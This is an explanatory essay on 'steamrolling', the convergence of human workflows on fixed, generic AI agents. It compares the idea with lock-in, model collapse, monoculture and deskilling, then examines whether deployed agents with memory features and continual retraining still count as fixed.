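# Steamrolling: how a deployed AI agent can pull human workflows and culture toward its own fixed behaviour

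## What steamrolling means and the argument behind it

Steamrolling is the convergence of human workflows and culture on the behaviour of widely adopted machines that do not change in return. People who work beside a machine every day may adjust to it. If the machine cannot adjust to them, and many homes and workplaces use the same one, their separate ways of doing things may drift toward its one way. Kuehn, La Delfa and three colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm named this process in a February 2025 position paper, *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*. The paper argues for a change of direction in machine learning research, using definitions and examples but no experiment. It has three short paragraphs on steamrolling, and most of the rest argues for a remedy, coexistence, in which agents and people keep changing each other without making the whole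 worse.

One example in the article is a robot that tidies homes and offices by identifying, classifying and sorting objects. Suppose three offices buy the same model. The accountants in one office keep everything for each client together, so a folder, a box of receipts and a borrowed calculator may share a shelf. An architects' studio keeps things by project and leaves half-built models out on a long table because people walking past comment on them. At a small publisher, a manuscript on the left of the editor's desk still needs a reader, and one on the right is ready for the printer. In all three offices, the robot sorts by kind, putting paper with paper, pens with pens, and the calculator in the electronics drawer.

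After a week of hunting for manuscripts, the publisher's staff could send the robot back or fence off the desk. They could also start marking manuscripts with coloured stickers, file them all together where the robot puts them anyway, and stop separating them into left and right. If the accountants and the architects make similar concessions, three offices that used to sort in three different ways will all sort the robot's way, without anyone having compared the methods and picked the best.

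### Embodied, stagnant, generic

The tidying robot is an embodied agent, an artificial agent that senses and acts in a physical environment. Kuehn and colleagues take their definition from *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), by Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, which emphasises the close coupling of sensing and movement. The definition is a slightly awkward fit, because Paolo and colleagues immediately add that such an agent acts on its surroundings and learns from the reaction. They are describing machines they want engineers to build, and they call today's large networks static by comparison. Kuehn and colleagues keep the sensing and acting but must drop the learning, because an agent that kept learning from its surroundings could not be stagnant.

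A stagnant agent has abilities and behaviour that were fixed at some point, usually before deployment, and do not develop through use. Deployment means putting a trained system to work where it is meant to operate. According to the argument, the problem comes from how engineers train these systems. A team that wants a robot to keep a polite distance in a crowded room collects examples of distances that people accept, trains the robot on some of them and tests it on others. This procedure assumes that there is a settled pattern to sample from and that it will not change. Fine-tuning, a further round of training that suits a model to a particular task, has the same problem because engineers choose that data in advance too. So even a robot that suits an office perfectly when it is delivered will suit it less well as the office changes.

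The same agents are also generic, which Kuehn and colleagues distinguish from general. General knowledge consists of principles that hold in most or all cases, while generic knowledge is what an agent applies across many cases without regard to what is particular about each. "Keep things that people use together close together" is a general rule that would lead to a different arrangement in each of the three offices, whereas the generic rule "Put paper with paper" would lead to the same arrangement in all of them. Kuehn and colleagues' own example is image generators, which produced white men when asked for a software engineer and darker-skinned women when asked for a housekeeper.

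The argument needs the robot to be both stagnant and generic, and a robot can be one without the other. If its maker had built it around the publisher's habits and then frozen it, it would be stagnant but not generic. It might keep the publisher working as it had in the past, but it wouldn't make the publisher more like the accountants. If every customer's robot received the same new sorting rule each month, the robots would be generic but not stagnant. The offices might all follow the rule, but they would have to keep changing with it.

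A generic agent lacks situated knowledge, which is what people know about their own place, tools and colleagues that no general dataset holds. Kuehn and colleagues contrast a factory, where engineers have configured the benches and machines for a purpose, with homes and offices, each of which is unique. An agent that relies only on broad patterns is at a disadvantage in homes and offices because it cannot draw on what the occupants know. It also adds nothing to their ongoing efforts to find better arrangements.

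In *Embodied Interaction*, an essay from around 2000 on how people and computers interact, Dourish gives a reason why such knowledge is hard to transfer. He argues that an action gets its meaning and value from its setting and loses both elsewhere. At the publisher, moving a manuscript to the left of a desk means it needs a reader, but the same move means nothing at the accountants'. A dataset of a million desks could record where every object lay and still leave out what its position meant. Dourish also uses "embodiment" to mean taking part in a world of shared practices rather than having a body, so a robot with wheels and arms may be hardly embodied.

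Kuehn and colleagues take a real example from a hospital, where Nygren and Henriksson studied in 1992 how physicians read medical records. The study found that a paper record card's handwriting, wear and other physical marks contributed to physicians' decisions about the patient and the activities surrounding the patient's care. A doctor might infer from a dog-eared card that colleagues had consulted it often, a detail that a clerk typing up the card would probably leave out. Kuehn and colleagues see this as a workplace whose culture is never final, because the staff, their surroundings and the interactions between them keep changing one another. An agent with fixed behaviour could not take part in this mutual change. The example is good evidence that situated knowledge exists and that people act on it, but it involves no agent, so it cannot show what happens to that knowledge when one is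 introduced.

### The notation, and where it stops

In the article, Kuehn and colleagues formalise part of this argument by writing a system as $S = \{A, H, E\}$, where $A$ is the agent, $H$ a human user and $E$ the environment. A subscript marks the time, so $A_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$ and $A_{t+1}$ is its state one step later. They then define two ways in which any two elements of the system, $X$ and $Y$, can interact.

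In a unilateral interaction, which they write $X_t \to Y_t$, $X$ changes $Y$ but $Y$ does not change $X$:

$$Y_{t+1} = f_Y(Y_t, X_t, y_t, x_t), \qquad X_{t+1} = f_X(X_t, x_t)$$

$x_t$ and $y_t$ are the actions that $X$ and $Y$ take at time $t$, and the functions $f_X$ and $f_Y$ turn the present situation into the next state. In the paper, both functions are unknown and dynamic, meaning that nobody can write them out and they may change over time. The next state of $Y$ depends on the states and actions of both sides, while the next state of $X$ depends on $X$ alone. If $X$ is the tidying robot and $Y$ is the editor at the publisher, how the editor works tomorrow depends partly on where the robot put the manuscripts today, but the robot's next state does not depend on the editor.

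A reciprocal interaction, $X_t \leftrightarrow Y_t$, keeps the equation for $Y$ and gives $X$ a matching one:

$$X_{t+1} = f_X(X_t, Y_t, x_t, y_t)$$

A robot that registered the editor moving manuscripts back to the desk, and from then on left them there, would fit this equation.

The word "state" should be defined more carefully. A robot that steers around the editor's chair ends up in a different position because of where the editor sat. If position is part of the robot's state, almost every machine with sensors interacts reciprocally and the contrast disappears. For the equations to work, the state must include only what lasts, above all the rule that determines how the robot acts on what it senses. Kuehn and colleagues seem to mean this, since they object in an appendix that most AI systems retain no changes from their users beyond the context window, the stretch of recent input that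 a language model can take into account.

The authors give no equation for steamrolling. Their basic system contains one human in one environment, although they say that further users are easy to add. They also define a second system, $S' = \{A^*, E', H'\}$, in which the same coexisting agent $A^*$ works with a different user in a different environment, but they compare only the quality of the two systems. No term measures how similar the practices in two offices are, which is what changes when practices converge. The authors also describe the danger inconsistently, in one place as interactions becoming "overly homogeneous" and in another as cultures and workflows converging on those that the agents dictate.

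A simple measure shows that these are different outcomes. Take a hundred kinds of object that all three offices own, and suppose that each office, like the robot, has a rule that assigns every kind to a place. Let the distance $d$ between two rules be the number of kinds on which they disagree. Whenever two offices disagree about something, at least one of them must also disagree with the robot about it. Therefore

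$$d(P_1, P_2) \le d(P_1, R) + d(P_2, R)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the rules of two offices and $R$ is the robot's. If each office comes within five objects of the robot, the two offices are within ten of each other. So convergence on the agent brings convergence among the offices, but the reverse does not hold. All three might respond to the robot by locking their papers in cabinets that it cannot open. They would then be more alike, and the robot would be the cause, yet their practice would be no closer to the robot's. Steamrolling in the strict sense requires the distance to $R$ to shrink.

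### Six claims

The short passage on steamrolling packs several steps together, and each of them could fail while others held:

1. Deployed agents are fixed. They do not develop through use.
2. They are generic. They apply the same broad patterns everywhere.
3. When such an agent shares a place with people, the people do the adapting.
4. With wide adoption, practices in different places converge on the agent's behaviour.
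5. This convergence stops exploration, meaning that people no longer try ways of doing things whose results they do not yet know.
6. This is a loss.

Kuehn and colleagues argue separately that agents are fixed and that they are generic. Their case rests on how engineers trained robots at the start of 2025, so it describes common practice in the field rather than a necessary property of machines. Some widely used software already departed from that practice. Paolo and colleagues point to social media recommendation systems, which learn almost entirely from their own users' behaviour.

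If an arrangement between a person and a machine changes while the machine stays the same, then the person or the surroundings must have changed. Kuehn and colleagues make nearly this argument, but it doesn't show which way people will adapt. The publisher's staff adapt if they take up the robot's filing system, but they also adapt if they learn to keep the robot shut in a cupboard. Steamrolling requires people to keep the agent and move toward its behaviour, and the support for that claim is thinner. Kuehn and colleagues note that fixed systems often force organisations to train the user or modify the environment. They also cite Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found that people who interacted with slightly biased AI systems grew more biased themselves, an effect that did not appear when people interacted with one another.

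Other material in the same article counts against the claim. The companies Jibo and Anki brought social robots to market with high expectations and failed, and the article connects such failures with the novelty effect, in which people lose interest once a robot's first appeal wears off. A robot that its owners no longer switch on can do little to reshape a household. The article also reports that ethnographers, who study people by observing them in their own surroundings, often find users constantly putting time and creative energy into fitting finished products into their lives. This supports the argument's premise that people adapt, but if each office adapts in its own way, the offices may stay as different as they were.

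The paper argues that convergence under wide adoption is already visible in text, and cites an estimate of how many computer science abstracts now carry the style of a language model. It offers no observed case for embodied agents. Sarkar introduced a related idea about the products of work, "mechanised convergence", earlier, in 2023, and *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) takes it up.

The claim also depends on one agent reaching many places, and this part of the argument has since gained some support. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes embodied foundation agents, systems trained so broadly that they can interpret many kinds of input and act in many settings. According to the theory, the more closely an agent fits this description, the more contexts it can enter and the more path dependence it can create, meaning that early choices make later alternatives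 harder to reach. For example, an office that has bought shelving to suit the robot would have to replace the shelves if it replaced the robot. The theory makes the example of one robot in three offices more realistic, but leaves open whether the offices would end up sorting in the same way.

Kuehn and colleagues expect steamrolling to inhibit divergence in each particular environment and reinforce existing behaviour. They base this on parallels from biology and design. Random drift, they write, accounts for most evolutionary change at the molecular level, and in fruit flies a protein called HSP90 affects how far body plans vary, with more variation appearing in warmer conditions. Designers alternate between widening the range of ideas and narrowing it. These parallels make it plausible that a community needs variation to find anything new, but they do not establish that an office stops experimenting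 once it sorts its shelves by kind. Its staff might have more time to experiment with things that matter more to them.

The paper mostly assumes that all this is a loss. To define coexistence, it introduces a quality function, $Q_O(t)$, which gives the quality of the whole system at time $t$ from the point of view of an observer $O$ inside it. This function could have helped support the judgement, but the paper leaves its content open, because quality means different things in different systems, and never uses it to compare a workplace before and after steamrolling. The most definite harm the paper names is to AI models. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that a model rapidly gets worse when it trains on an ever narrower range of data, such as its own output, so a narrowing of human practice could degrade the data from which later agents learn. On the human side, the paper cites research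 suggesting that diverse local groups are good at innovation.

That allows for convergence that people would welcome. The publisher's stickers may well be better than the old code of left and right, since a new employee could read them on the first day. A hospital that replaced its paper cards with a common electronic record might lose what doctors had inferred from the cards' wear, but two doctors in different wards could read the new record at the same time.

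## How steamrolling differs from lock-in, monoculture and ordinary tool learning

Steamrolling resembles several other ideas, mostly developed for other purposes, about people or machines settling into a single pattern. Evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. They usually differ in who learns from whom, so the tidying robot is a useful comparison because it learns from nobody.

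### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, proposed that chatbots and their users form an echo chamber, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn them again from people who now hold them more firmly. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. They predict that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

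Their model has $N$ agents, one AI and $N-1$ people, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Imagine a hundred editors and a chatbot estimating how many days an average manuscript takes to proofread. At every step each of them, the chatbot included, takes a noisy measurement of their own. Averaging these gives a private estimate, which grows more precise at a steady rate. Each agent also holds an aggregate belief, which blends the private estimate with what the agent hears from others. A trust matrix sets the blend. For the chatbot and just two editors it is

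$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each further editor adds a $\lambda_1$ to the top row, a $\lambda_2$ to the first column and zeros everywhere else. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s stated confidence. Zero means ignoring it, and one means taking it at face value. The top row belongs to the AI, so $\lambda_1$ is how strongly it learns from each person, and $\lambda_2$ is how far each person trusts the AI. The remaining zeros mean that people do not talk to one another. If $p_t$ lists the precision of everyone's private estimates and $q_t$ the precision of their aggregate beliefs, then

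$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

The trouble comes from double counting. An editor tells the chatbot that proofreading takes ten days, the chatbot works this into its answer, and the editor treats the answer as independent confirmation. The chatbot then learns from an editor who is more confident than before. Each round trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Below one, the echoes fade and the measurements win. Above one, the echoes grow exponentially while the measurements add precision only at a steady rate, so errors made early on outweigh everything that anyone measures later. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

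$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the group has zero probability of settling on the truth, and that otherwise it settles there with probability one. (Their theorem as printed uses the symbol for private estimates, which would reach the truth in any case. The proof concerns the aggregate beliefs.)

With $N = 101$ the condition becomes $100\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which holds whenever both weights exceed 0.1. So people and the AI could discount each other almost tenfold and still lock in a false belief. At weights of 0.2, each round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by four. Lock-in is harder with a private assistant that has a single user, because $N = 2$ requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. A very large $N$ doesn't guarantee lock-in either, since people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

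If $\lambda_1$ is zero, the AI learns nothing from people. The product is then zero however much they trust it, so the condition fails. Influence passes only from the AI to the people, and everyone ends up with the right answer. The tidying robot's $\lambda_1$ is zero. In the model, then, lock-in requires an AI that learns from its users, whereas steamrolling comes from one that does not. An engineer who fixed steamrolling by having the robot learn from every office could cause lock-in.

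Even with $\lambda_1$ at zero, the AI in the model keeps taking its own measurements, so it is not a frozen agent. If it stopped measuring and kept repeating one answer with the same stated confidence, the editors would still escape, because their own evidence would keep growing while the weight of its answer stayed the same. Steamrolling concerns matters where people often have no such evidence to collect. For example, nobody at the publisher can measure whether an unread manuscript truly belongs on the left side of a desk. Modelling steamrolling therefore requires a different set-up, in which people average their practice with the machine's.

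The end point is also harder to predict under lock-in, because chance errors at the start can lead the group almost anywhere. Under steamrolling, the group should end up following the rule the robot arrived with.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy that had read the whole group's opinions. On all four topics the group drifted close to one extreme. The authority learned from the group here too, so the simulation illustrates lock-in but does not directly show what a fixed agent would do.

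### The WildChat test

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on a site mirroring ChatGPT, over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations, most of which came from people using the site to run software. A language model extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, $\mathcal{T}$, with related concepts on the same branch. To score the diversity of a collection $\mathcal{C}$, the researchers drew pairs of concepts $u$ and $v$ from it and found the smallest branch holding both, $\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}$:

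$$D = \frac{\log|\mathcal{T}| - \log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log|\mathcal{T}|}$$

The bars denote the number of concepts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. A score of 1 means the concepts have nothing in common, and 0 means they are all the same. The main tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

If the hypothesis is right, users' concepts should become less diverse over time, and this decline should speed up on the dates when the site switched to a new version trained on newer human data. A change in the trend on those dates would help distinguish the new version's effect from most other influences, such as changes in who uses the site, because those act gradually.

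The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. On the value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo ones, though across all concepts it fell for both. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. But at the later GPT-3.5-turbo switch, the downturn was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and on one the trend turned upward. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, date and other differences between them. All six estimates linked version changes to lower diversity, but only two were significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

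Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence. They warn that what looks like an effect of the switch could come from another event around the same time. They are not certain why the drops occur, and they ask for randomised experiments. They also assume that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general, since OpenAI may never have trained on these particular conversations.

Steamrolling could also explain the drops. When OpenAI replaced a fixed model, people who had almost finished adjusting to it would have to start again, whether or not the new model had learned anything from them. That could produce a downward bend at the version change. The test cannot separate steamrolling from lock-in because the new training data and the new behaviour arrived on the same day. An update that changed the model's behaviour without any new human data could separate them, since steamrolling would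 cause a bend there and lock-in would not.

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo conversations does not fit either well. A more serious problem for steamrolling is that the score compares users' concepts only with one another, not with the model's. Users would also score as more alike if more of them asked the same homework questions. Without a measure of whether users moved toward the model, the WildChat results are compatible with steamrolling but hardly count as evidence for it.

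### Lock-in from learning too slowly

A second use of "lock-in" comes much closer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it at a learning rate $\lambda$, while also drawing the user toward that estimate with strength $\alpha$. Meanwhile the social world changes, and the user learns from it at rate $w$. If the world changes at a constant speed $v$, the user ends up trailing behind it by

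$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

At the default settings of their simulations ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$), this puts the user 40 steps behind the world, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. Reducing the assistant's learning rate to a tenth of its default increases the lag to 220 steps. As the rate approaches zero, the lag grows without limit.

So in this model the harm grows as the AI learns less from its user, the reverse of what happens in the model by Qiu and colleagues. Steamrolling shares this feature, but it also pulls many users toward one common pattern. The assistants in this model don't do that, because each one models its own user and holds that person to their own past. Tomašev and colleagues do include a force that pulls people together, but it comes from people's neighbours rather than from the assistants.

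### Model collapse

Model collapse refers to a decline in models, regardless of any effect on people. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as generative models getting worse when developers train each new generation on more and more output from earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known account in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The term has since spread widely, and its meaning now varies. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict.

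A company could cause model collapse without a single user by training a series of models on one another's output. Steamrolling happens through use, so three offices could drift toward the robot's sorting for years even if its maker never trained another robot. Researchers disagree about how easily collapse happens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* treats it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model draws on stable sources. The 2026 analysis also includes models whose estimates never change. A stagnant robot resembles these, so it could steamroll an office without getting worse at sorting.

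The two problems can still make each other worse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes the loop in the data from a loop in behaviour, where AI shapes what people do and developers then collect records of that behaviour as fresh data. The usual remedies for collapse, which include filtering out synthetic content and paying for new human-made material, keep the data clean but cannot make people's behaviour independent of AI again. If the robot's maker photographed shelves that office staff had arranged by hand, every picture would be authentic, but the shelves might all still follow the robot's system.

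### Monoculture and technological lock-in

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines algorithmic monoculture as a situation in which all decisions of a certain type use the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) also includes separate systems that share components, such as training data. Neither definition requires anyone to change their habits.

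Hiring is the standard example of monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. Bommasani and colleagues worry that when employers share a system, the same people could be rejected everywhere, which they call outcome homogenization. Kleinberg and Raghavan found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that two firms may each do better by choosing a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own methods, yet together hire worse candidates than if both had kept those methods, because two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement used twice. All this can happen without steamrolling, even if every applicant sends the résumé they would have written anyway.

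Hedden and Raghavan think critics overstate the harm. If the number of jobs is fixed, a single algorithm leaves as many people without one as many algorithms would, and the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. They add that a monoculture need not be fixed, because firms regularly experiment with their algorithms. Steamrolling needs something near a monoculture to spread from one office to many, but it also needs people to adapt. The hiring case would be closer to steamrolling if applicants everywhere began writing résumés in the style the screener favoured.

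Technological lock-in, an older idea from economics, does involve people changing what they do. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everybody joins it, even if it isn't the better side. His main model is about rival technologies, many of which improve as more people adopt them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into one such technology even if it is inefficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily undo the result.

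Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a simple numerical example of lock-in. Half of all buyers initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even the buyers who preferred B get more value from A, so no one else buys B.

The QWERTY keyboard is the most disputed real example. In the economist Paul David's account, which Puffert summarises, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, so more people trained on them. David believed this shut out a better keyboard, the Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the Dvorak's advantage was 2% to 6% at most, and that suppliers with a superior product would have had good reason to promote it. They disagreed about whether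 QWERTY was a bad choice, but both sides accepted that typists had converged on it.

In technological lock-in, the pull comes from other users. A typist benefits from QWERTY because employers and other typists use it. The publisher gains nothing when the accountants also sort by kind, and its staff would be under the same pressure if they owned the only tidying robot. Drivers on Arthur's island converge without any machine to adapt to. The two processes can combine when switching costs keep an office adapting to a robot it would otherwise return.

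### Learning a tool and losing a skill

In ordinary tool learning, people acquire the habits that a tool needs so that they can do what they already wanted to do. An accountant might learn to keep cables off the floor so that a robot can get past, but still keep a client's folder, receipts and calculator together on one shelf. If the accountant starts keeping the calculator in the electronics drawer because the robot keeps putting it there, the accountant's way of working has moved toward the robot's. In practice, one kind of change can gradually become the other. A fair test is whether offices still differ from each other after the training. For example, two firms can send their staff on the same spreadsheet course and still keep their books quite differently.

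Loss of skill means that people come to need a machine for work they once did unaided. One route to it is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines cognitive offloading and model collapse in a single model that tracks human cognition, data quality and AI capability. In a simple simulation, heavier reliance on AI pushes all three toward a poorer, less diverse state. The AI in this loop is retrained on people's output, so the loop has more in common with the lock-in hypothesis than with steamrolling, where the agent's behaviour stays fixed.

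People can lose a skill without their workflow converging on the robot's behaviour. An editor who relies on the robot to fetch manuscripts may forget how to find them, even though the publisher still keeps unread ones on the left. The accountants could be steamrolled without losing any skill, if they adopted the robot's filing in full but were still able to go back to sorting by client. Losing that ability would make it harder to go back.

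### Hard cases

Millions of people have adapted to a keyboard layout that doesn't change in response to how they type. This isn't steamrolling, because a keyboard is not an agent and makes no choices for the typist about what to write. If adapting to any fixed object were enough, stairs and door handles would steamroll people too, and the term would add nothing to "tool". A keyboard that suggests the next word is closer to qualifying, because it takes over part of a choice that writers used to make themselves, and they might come to prefer its choices.

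A traffic light on a timer fails to meet the definition for a similar reason, as it senses nothing. One that detects waiting cars is harder to exclude. It senses and acts, it follows much the same rule at every junction, and it may lengthen a green phase without any lasting change in that rule. Drivers who once settled priority by local custom, waving or flashing their headlights, now all follow the light. This strictly meets the definition, even though the law enforces the light's signals and people chose the rule before any machine applied it. Few drivers would want the old customs back, so the example shows that the definition describes a process and leaves open whether the result is bad.

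Fixed agents can also change people without making them more like the agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots behaving at random helped people in a network to coordinate. The people did not start behaving at random, so this was not steamrolling. In other experiments the paper cites, artificial players that always cooperated helped to sustain cooperation among people who might otherwise have given up on it. These people's behaviour did move toward the bots', and the same effect on a large scale would count as steamrolling, though a welcome case of it.

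What about a fixed agent that differs from place to place? If the maker tailors each robot to its office before freezing it, each robot holds the staff to their own office's past. Using the earlier count of disagreements over a hundred kinds of object,

$$d(P_1, P_2) \ge d(R_1, R_2) - d(P_1, R_1) - d(P_2, R_2)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rules of the two robots. If the robots disagree about 60 kinds of object, and each office comes within five of its own robot, the offices must still disagree about at least 50. This is the kind of lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe, and it does not count as steamrolling. The verdict would change if the tailoring were superficial and the robots' rules were nearly the same underneath.

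In the last case, the robot receives a new sorting rule each month, the same one everywhere, so it is generic but not stagnant. This still counts as steamrolling if the maker writes each update without regard to what happens in the offices, and the offices keep following the robot as it changes. The equation that Kuehn and colleagues give for a unilateral interaction covers this case because it allows the machine's state to change over time, as long as the people affected have no part in the change.

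An agent's influence is no longer a clear case of steamrolling when its maker builds updates from users' data. If a thousand offices contribute equally, each supplies one thousandth of the data, so the agent still looks unresponsive to the people in any one office. Across all thousand offices, though, the agent is learning from the people who are learning from it, and the lock-in hypothesis describes that loop better than steamrolling does.

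## Whether deployed agents are fixed and generic

The first two of the six claims, that deployed agents are fixed and that they are generic, were about the agents Kuehn and colleagues saw in early 2025. Since then, chatbots have become much better at keeping notes on their users, and the makers of one coding tool have begun releasing retrained models several times a day. The word "fixed" has at least four meanings, and whether such systems still count as fixed depends on which one is meant.

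### Four senses of "fixed"

"Fixed" most often refers to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. After the freeze, conversations do not change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers work this way. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training. In this first sense, then, an assistant's behaviour does not come to depend on the people around it.

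The same model can still adapt within one conversation. The blog post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a few examples are enough to teach a model a writing style or a team's coding conventions, and that some context windows hold the equivalent of a 300-page book. If a publisher's staff tell an assistant that manuscripts on the left of the desk still need a reader, it can follow the rule straight away. Their instructions shape its behaviour only until the conversation ends, because nothing passes from the context window to the weights, and they have to explain the rule again in the next conversation.

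Stored memory is meant to tailor an agent's answers to each user with less effort from the user. In April 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to save facts that a user asked it to remember. A year later it added a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it began releasing a stronger version. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares answers to the same question with and without memory. Without memory, a user planning a few free days in Singapore gets the standard sights, an answer OpenAI calls "generic". With memory, the plan centres on wildlife photography and a hotel with strong air conditioning, because the user had mentioned both before. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and recall of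 facts from 67.9% to 82.8%.

Anthropic sells something similar to companies that build their own agents. According to its *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a scheduled process called dreaming reviews an agent's past sessions and identifies recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer that credits memory with a 97% drop in first-pass errors. None of this changes the model's weights. The agents write plain-text notes and consult them in later sessions. Claw Times quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert: "We're not changing the model itself through dreaming."

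Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee fixed behaviour. If an agent's state includes everything about it that lasts, as the equations for reciprocal interaction require, the notes are part of that state. The notes depend on the user and affect later answers. This is an exception to the first claim, at least for people who leave memory switched on.

The notes may capture only part of how a workplace operates. OpenAI's examples are things people say outright, such as which camera they own or that they are vegetarian. The publisher's staff may never mention the left side of the desk, because everyone there already knows what it means. Anthropic's process also records workflows that the agents converge on, so the notes could preserve the agents' habits along with the team's.

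In the fourth sense, an agent is fixed until its maker replaces it with a new version. Its behaviour then changes, perhaps abruptly, but the change depends on local people only if their behaviour influenced the new version. OpenAI says on its help pages that it may train on the chats and saved memories of users who leave the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. By default, it does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers. An office with a business subscription will therefore normally contribute nothing to the next model, though other people's conversations may influence it.

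### The train-then-fix pattern

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that most of them stop learning once they are deployed, a pattern it calls train-then-fix. Examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and systems that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors. These examples suggest that the pattern is common, but a few famous projects can't show what share of deployed agents follow it.

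The authors think this is a mistake wherever two conditions hold. The world must be too complex for the agent to master in training, and a trustworthy reward must still be available after deployment. They call this measurable deployment. A program that has completely solved checkers has nothing left to learn, but most agents face a world that keeps changing, for four reasons:

- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like.
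- It changes for reasons outside the agent's control, such as seasons, new regulations or worn hardware.
- People change their goals. An office that once wanted clear desks may decide that it would rather find things quickly.
- Situations arise that training never covered, which the authors consider inevitable because the world is richer than any agent inside it can represent.

Under train-then-fix, an agent's performance declines until engineers find it unacceptable and retrain the agent, and then the decline starts again. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed controller fails as the friction builds up, while one that continues learning keeps working.

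But the first of the four reasons can also work in the opposite direction. Accommodation, the changes people make so that a machine can work, can remove the signs of poor performance that would have led someone to change the machine. Suppose the publisher's staff give up their left-and-right system because the robot keeps undoing it. Complaints about misplaced manuscripts will stop, and the robot will appear to be doing better. An engineer who is waiting for performance to fall will see no reason to retrain it.

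The authors consider the objection that companies already adapt their models by retraining them regularly. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but they want the agent to decide when and how to update, since human engineers can only act on what they know. For steamrolling, whose behaviour the update reflects matters more than who starts it. A robot that engineers retrained every spring on the habits of one office would be more responsive to that office than one that updated itself hourly on data from everywhere else.

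### Cursor Tab and the meaning of acceptance

Behdin and colleagues' first example of a deployed agent that keeps learning is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in the Cursor code editor. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. In a September 2025 company post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Their team retrains the model on users' decisions, and releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

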